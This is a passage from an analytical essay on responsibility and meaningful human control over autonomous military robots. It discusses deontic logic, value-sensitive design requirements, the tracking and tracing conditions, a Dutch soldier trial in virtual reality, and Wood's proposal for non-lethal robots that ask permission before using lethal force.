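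Deontic logic also has trouble with duties that arise because someone has already broken another duty. Roderick Chisholm described the puzzle in 1963, and it applies to the designer. She ought to allow enough time. If she does, she ought not to warn the army that the window is too short, since that would be false. If she does not, she ought to warn it. In fact, she does not allow enough time. Written in the usual way, these four statements imply in standard deontic logic that she both ought and ought not to give the warning. Dating the duties removes the contradiction here. While she is designing the aircraft, she ought to allow enough time. Once she has delivered it with a 3-second window, she ought to warn the army, though the earlier breach still counts against her.

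Lokhorst had promised engineers a logic precise enough to program. Wiegel tried something close to this and had to translate his formulas into code by hand. He also noted that automatic reasoning in such logics might be too slow to be practical. He concluded that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing" it. On this view, the formulas are mainly for people, such as an engineer who wants to know what a robot's users must be able to do, or an investigator working out who could have prevented a death.

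Neither of them can derive the duties from the logic. Wiegel deliberately left open where obligations come from, so that his system would work with any moral theory. The same symbols could express an order to take no prisoners just as clearly, and derivations from that order would be just as valid. Showing that a designer owes an operator enough time to check a target requires an argument from the laws of war, the designer's contract or morality. Sparrow could accept every step of the timed example and still ask why a designer who has openly warned the army about the 3-second window owes anyone more than that warning.

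## Designing robots so that people can answer for them

Engineers can make a weapon easier to control, mostly before they deliver it, but warning an army about the weapon's faults does not have that effect. Judging by their other work, Lokhorst and van den Hoven probably asked engineers to treat responsibility as a design requirement, like range or accuracy, so that the people who use a robot can still do what they ought to do. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood cites their chapter as a compelling reply to the objection that nobody could answer for a robot's mistakes. He bases his own proposal, that robots should disable enemies instead of killing them, on a different argument about unnecessary killing.

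In his 2013 lecture, Lokhorst more explicitly recommended giving up robot ethics, in which robots themselves reason about right and wrong, for roboethics, in which people reason about robots. He saw several problems with programming a moral theory into a robot, including the endless weighing of consequences. A utilitarian robot would need a way to measure happiness. A Kantian one would have to find rules that everyone could accept if everyone followed them, which he called a gigantic thought experiment with no single answer. Robots with several duties or virtues would not know what to do when these conflicted, and robots that obeyed divine commands would have to choose which god to obey.

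He had more hope for robots that do no moral reasoning of their own but behave well because of how people have built them. Engineers might even give them virtues such as courage, compassion and persistence. Designers therefore have to give robots the values that people care about, which is why he considered the designers' ethics decisive. He also wanted trained personnel in the loop, and they had to know the Geneva Conventions.

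The demands for a human in the loop and for compassionate robots are both too vague to build from. A guard counts as in the loop whether he has a clear view and several minutes to decide or a blurred image and three seconds. An engineer cannot test a robot for compassion until someone has decided what a compassionate robot would do.

### From a value to a list of requirements

Value-sensitive design is meant to close this distance. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that it starts at the beginning of a project because moral aims can make a difference only while a technology's design can still change. A team first names a value and states the norms it implies, meaning what people must do or be able to do if the design is to respect that value. It then turns each norm into requirements precise enough to check whether a product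 meets them, and tests the result with the people it affects. If the test goes badly, the team revises the design or the requirements.

Harbers, Baar and Peeters applied this approach to responsibility in *Designing for Responsibility* and proposed five desiderata for military robots. They began with an ordinary gun, whose design supports most people's judgment that whoever fired it is to blame. Acting responsibly is harder with a decision-support system that nobody can understand or a weapon that may go off by accident. These examples suggest that users should be able to understand a robot and that it should attack only when they mean it to.

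Suppose designers want someone to be able to answer for each attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) says moral responsibility usually requires agency over one's decisions, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act as one intends while events unfold. It also uses a distinction from a book by Crawford between "bad apples", soldiers who know how they should behave and deliberately do otherwise, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to stay clear about what they ought to do, partly because of their surroundings. Mad apples are not responsible in the same way. A confusing screen or an impossible deadline could cause a conscientious soldier to lose that clarity.

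These conditions can serve as norms. Another norm is that other people must be able to find out what happened, which follows from the idea of answering to somebody. The table illustrates how a team might continue from there.

| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A person can know whether the attack is lawful | The screen shows the target and the reasons for selecting it, for longer than a careful check takes | Soldiers judge recorded scenes, some of which show people surrendering |
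| That person can prevent it | An abort command works until the weapon is released, and a lost radio link cancels the attack | Testers send the command late and cut the link without warning |
| That person knows the decision is theirs | A named, trained person accepts responsibility before the mission | Interviewers ask the designer, commander and operator separately who would answer for a mistake |
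| Others can check what happened | The system records what it detected, what it displayed and what each person ordered | An investigator who was not present reconstructs the attack |

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) identify two difficult parts of this work: choosing whom to involve and who is responsible for which part of the design, and translating values into requirements. For example, designers must specify what safety means and how a machine can assess it before the machine can warn anyone that a situation is unsafe.

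Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the wider problem with an invented military base in a city, where suicide bombers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle inside a defined zone once a guard gives the order. The base is so cramped that its staff cannot always stay out of the zone. Whoever draws the zone has therefore decided which bystanders are at risk before the guard sees a car, and a design team that tested only the guard's screen would miss that decision. They also want governments, designers, developers and users to keep giving one another feedback after the guns are in service, because circumstances and values change.

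The requirements in the table have a serious drawback because they remove much of what armies want from autonomy. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) attribute the demand for autonomy to fast combat and unreliable radio links, as Sparrow did, and add that a large swarm would need too many operators without it. If a weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, an enemy could defeat it by jamming that link. A weapon that waits for a careful human check is too slow to stop a hypersonic missile.

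Van Diggelen and colleagues respond by spreading control over time. In real-time control, a person decides when the moral problem arises, with the latest information but perhaps too little time. In prior control, the person decides earlier, with time to think but less knowledge of the situations the machine will face. For instance, someone could protect civilians' privacy by forbidding a surveillance drone, before its flight, to fly low over them, or could watch the flight and take over when civilians appear. People can also combine the two methods.

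Another form of prior control is to limit where a machine may act alone. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun system, fires autonomously only at fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that armies could similarly restrict armed land robots to open battlefields and keep them out of cities. This would protect many civilians, but it would do little for the soldiers in Sparrow's surrender case, because soldiers surrender on open battlefields too.

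### Meaningful human control

These requirements are supposed to secure what campaigners and diplomats call meaningful human control, which is control strong enough for people to remain morally responsible for what a system does. The campaign group Article 36 promoted it as a principle for all future weapons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that designers and policymakers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. They denied that a human presence was enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has little control.

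Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that he should go out and help someone, but cannot bring himself to leave the house, does not respond to reasons in the required way. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, and set one condition for each requirement.

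The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. Such a system would detect any children at the target, would not report children who were not there, and would hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to. Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. In one experiment, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a weapon that recognised surrender only by a white flag could pass every test in which people waved one.

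The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that same person to account for its effects. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it safely, while the commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody has bad intentions, yet no single person meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this a responsibility gap. Unlike Sparrow's gap, it does not require a machine with reasons of its own, so it could arise with much simpler weapons.

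Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quoted a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a commander would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. She would have to consider its accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians might be nearby, and whether it could follow the laws of war there. She would also have to ask whether it needed closer supervision, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could take it over, and how well its operators were trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders would manage all this merely because official procedures required it, so they counted training as part of the design.

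They also extended van den Hoven's idea of meta-task responsibility to designers. Pilots must check that an aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision is responsible because of that earlier failure. But every pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, the responsibility may lie with that person instead. Designers must at least not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. Lokhorst and van den Hoven can therefore explain why a designer owes users more than a warning, though they do not prove that designers have this duty.

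The theory adds a standard for judging the weapon itself, as well as the people around it. It is also more permissive than Lokhorst's lecture, which rejected all autonomous robots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that a highly autonomous weapon might one day remain under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack. They agreed with critics that existing robots could not meet the tracking condition on a chaotic modern battlefield. Sparrow's aircraft would not meet it either, because it bombed the surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The theory therefore supports Sparrow's conclusion about that aircraft, but not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

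Veluwenkamp (2022) objected that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, typically a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. In war, a commander might order an attack on a house because he thinks it is full of fighters, when it is actually full of prisoners. A weapon that tracked his motivating reasons would destroy the house, while one that tracked normative reasons would spare it.

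Veluwenkamp found that the engineers and philosophers who developed the theory mostly wrote about intentions, plans and goals, which are close to motivating reasons. He argued that the condition must concern normative reasons instead. People who are drugged or manipulated still have beliefs and desires that cause their actions, but they lack control because they do not respond to the good reasons they have for doing something else.

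His reading protects the prisoners, but it fits badly with another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's claims. They imagined a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They said she has meaningful control because the weapon responds to her reasons, however bad. If the weapon had to respond to normative reasons, it would fail the tracking condition, and she would lack meaningful control even though she is plainly guilty. A robot that fits his reading would also be harder to build. An engineer can ask officers what they intend, but programming what they ought to intend would require the kind of moral theory that Lokhorst thought nobody had.

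Veluwenkamp also argued that for tracking to help decide who is responsible, reasons have to belong to particular people, so that a commander can have one that a designer lacks. Many consequentialists deny this, because they think everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome. They would have to reject the theory or find another way to divide responsibility.

### A trial with soldiers

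van Diggelen and colleagues tried an early design with soldiers in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They chose an unarmed robot shaped like a dog, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and assumed it had the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In their scenario, an explosion has damaged a block of flats in an invented country called Maresland, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims. Another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

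Eight soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. The researchers varied the robot's situation. It worked within sight of the soldier or out of sight, searched a house, helped decide which victims needed treatment first, or lost its network connection. Several participants said meaningful human control mattered to them, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they did not know what a robot they could not see was doing, and they had trouble telling friend from foe.

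The researchers responded with a requirement to limit communication between soldiers and robots, and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. More prior control would mean fewer approvals, but it could make the participants' other complaint worse, because a robot following earlier instructions may spend more time working unobserved. A screen that shows what the robot is doing without requiring a decision might help with both problems.

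The trial had eight participants and no armed robot, so it is better evidence of problems to look for than of how a weapon would perform. It also mainly measured how much control the soldiers felt they had. Van Diggelen and colleagues also recommend measuring whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later thought the team had acted ethically. The first matters most for responsibility, because an operator can feel in control of a robot that has given him almost no information, and it would be unfair to blame him for trusting that feeling.

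### Robots that ask before they kill

Wood questioned whether designers should let a robot decide to kill. He first granted the arguments for autonomous weapons. Robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and never act out of anger. In a 2006 US Army survey that he cited, 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines in Iraq admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily. A robot can also move closer to confirm a target, because losing a machine matters much less than losing a soldier.

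Wood argued that a robot this capable would have little need to kill. Armies defeat each other by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight. A robot with excellent aim could disable a soldier by shooting at the limbs or lower torso, with much less risk of death. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood reasoned that if disabling enemies works as well as killing them, an autonomous weapon designed to kill breaks this rule. A government that regards insurgents as criminals has another reason for restraint, because it should try to arrest them and put them on trial.

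If killing did seem necessary, the robot could ask a human for permission. Wood thought this would leave a person responsible while keeping most of the benefits of autonomy. In air combat there might be no time to ask before each shot, so he suggested that an aircraft could ask when it first detected an enemy. A human could then give blanket permission for whatever force the aircraft considered appropriate. If nobody answered, it could still act in ways it did not expect to be lethal.

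Blanket permission defeats much of the purpose of requesting permission, because the person who grants it knows little more about the individual deaths than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. In the surrender case, an officer might give permission while the enemy column was still fighting, and the aircraft could act on it after the soldiers had laid down their weapons. Designers could make permission expire when the situation changes, but then the aircraft would have to recognise a surrender. Using non-lethal force does not remove the problem of responsibility either, since somebody would still have to answer for a war crime if a robot shot surrendering soldiers in the knees.

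The main military objection is that robots designed to spare lives might fight less effectively. Wood admitted that he had no direct reply, because the laws of war allow more violence if it serves a military purpose and is proportionate. He argued instead that states must show both that lethal robots have a significant advantage and that a human could not make the lethal decisions for them. He added that a Hellfire missile cost about $117,000 and a rifle round cents at most, so small drones with light weapons might be a better investment. That comparison is weak, since a missile can destroy a vehicle or building that a rifle cannot. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, because supporters of lethal robots are the ones who promise such accurate machines.

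The burden of proof has a basis in law. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive's wording does not specify how much time or information a person must have. Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and nine had called for a ban on fully autonomous ones by November 2015, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Countries have been slower to agree on what designers must provide. Heijnen and colleagues report that two Dutch government advisory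 councils found no internationally agreed definition of meaningful human control in 2021, beyond the principle that human judgment should always be preserved.
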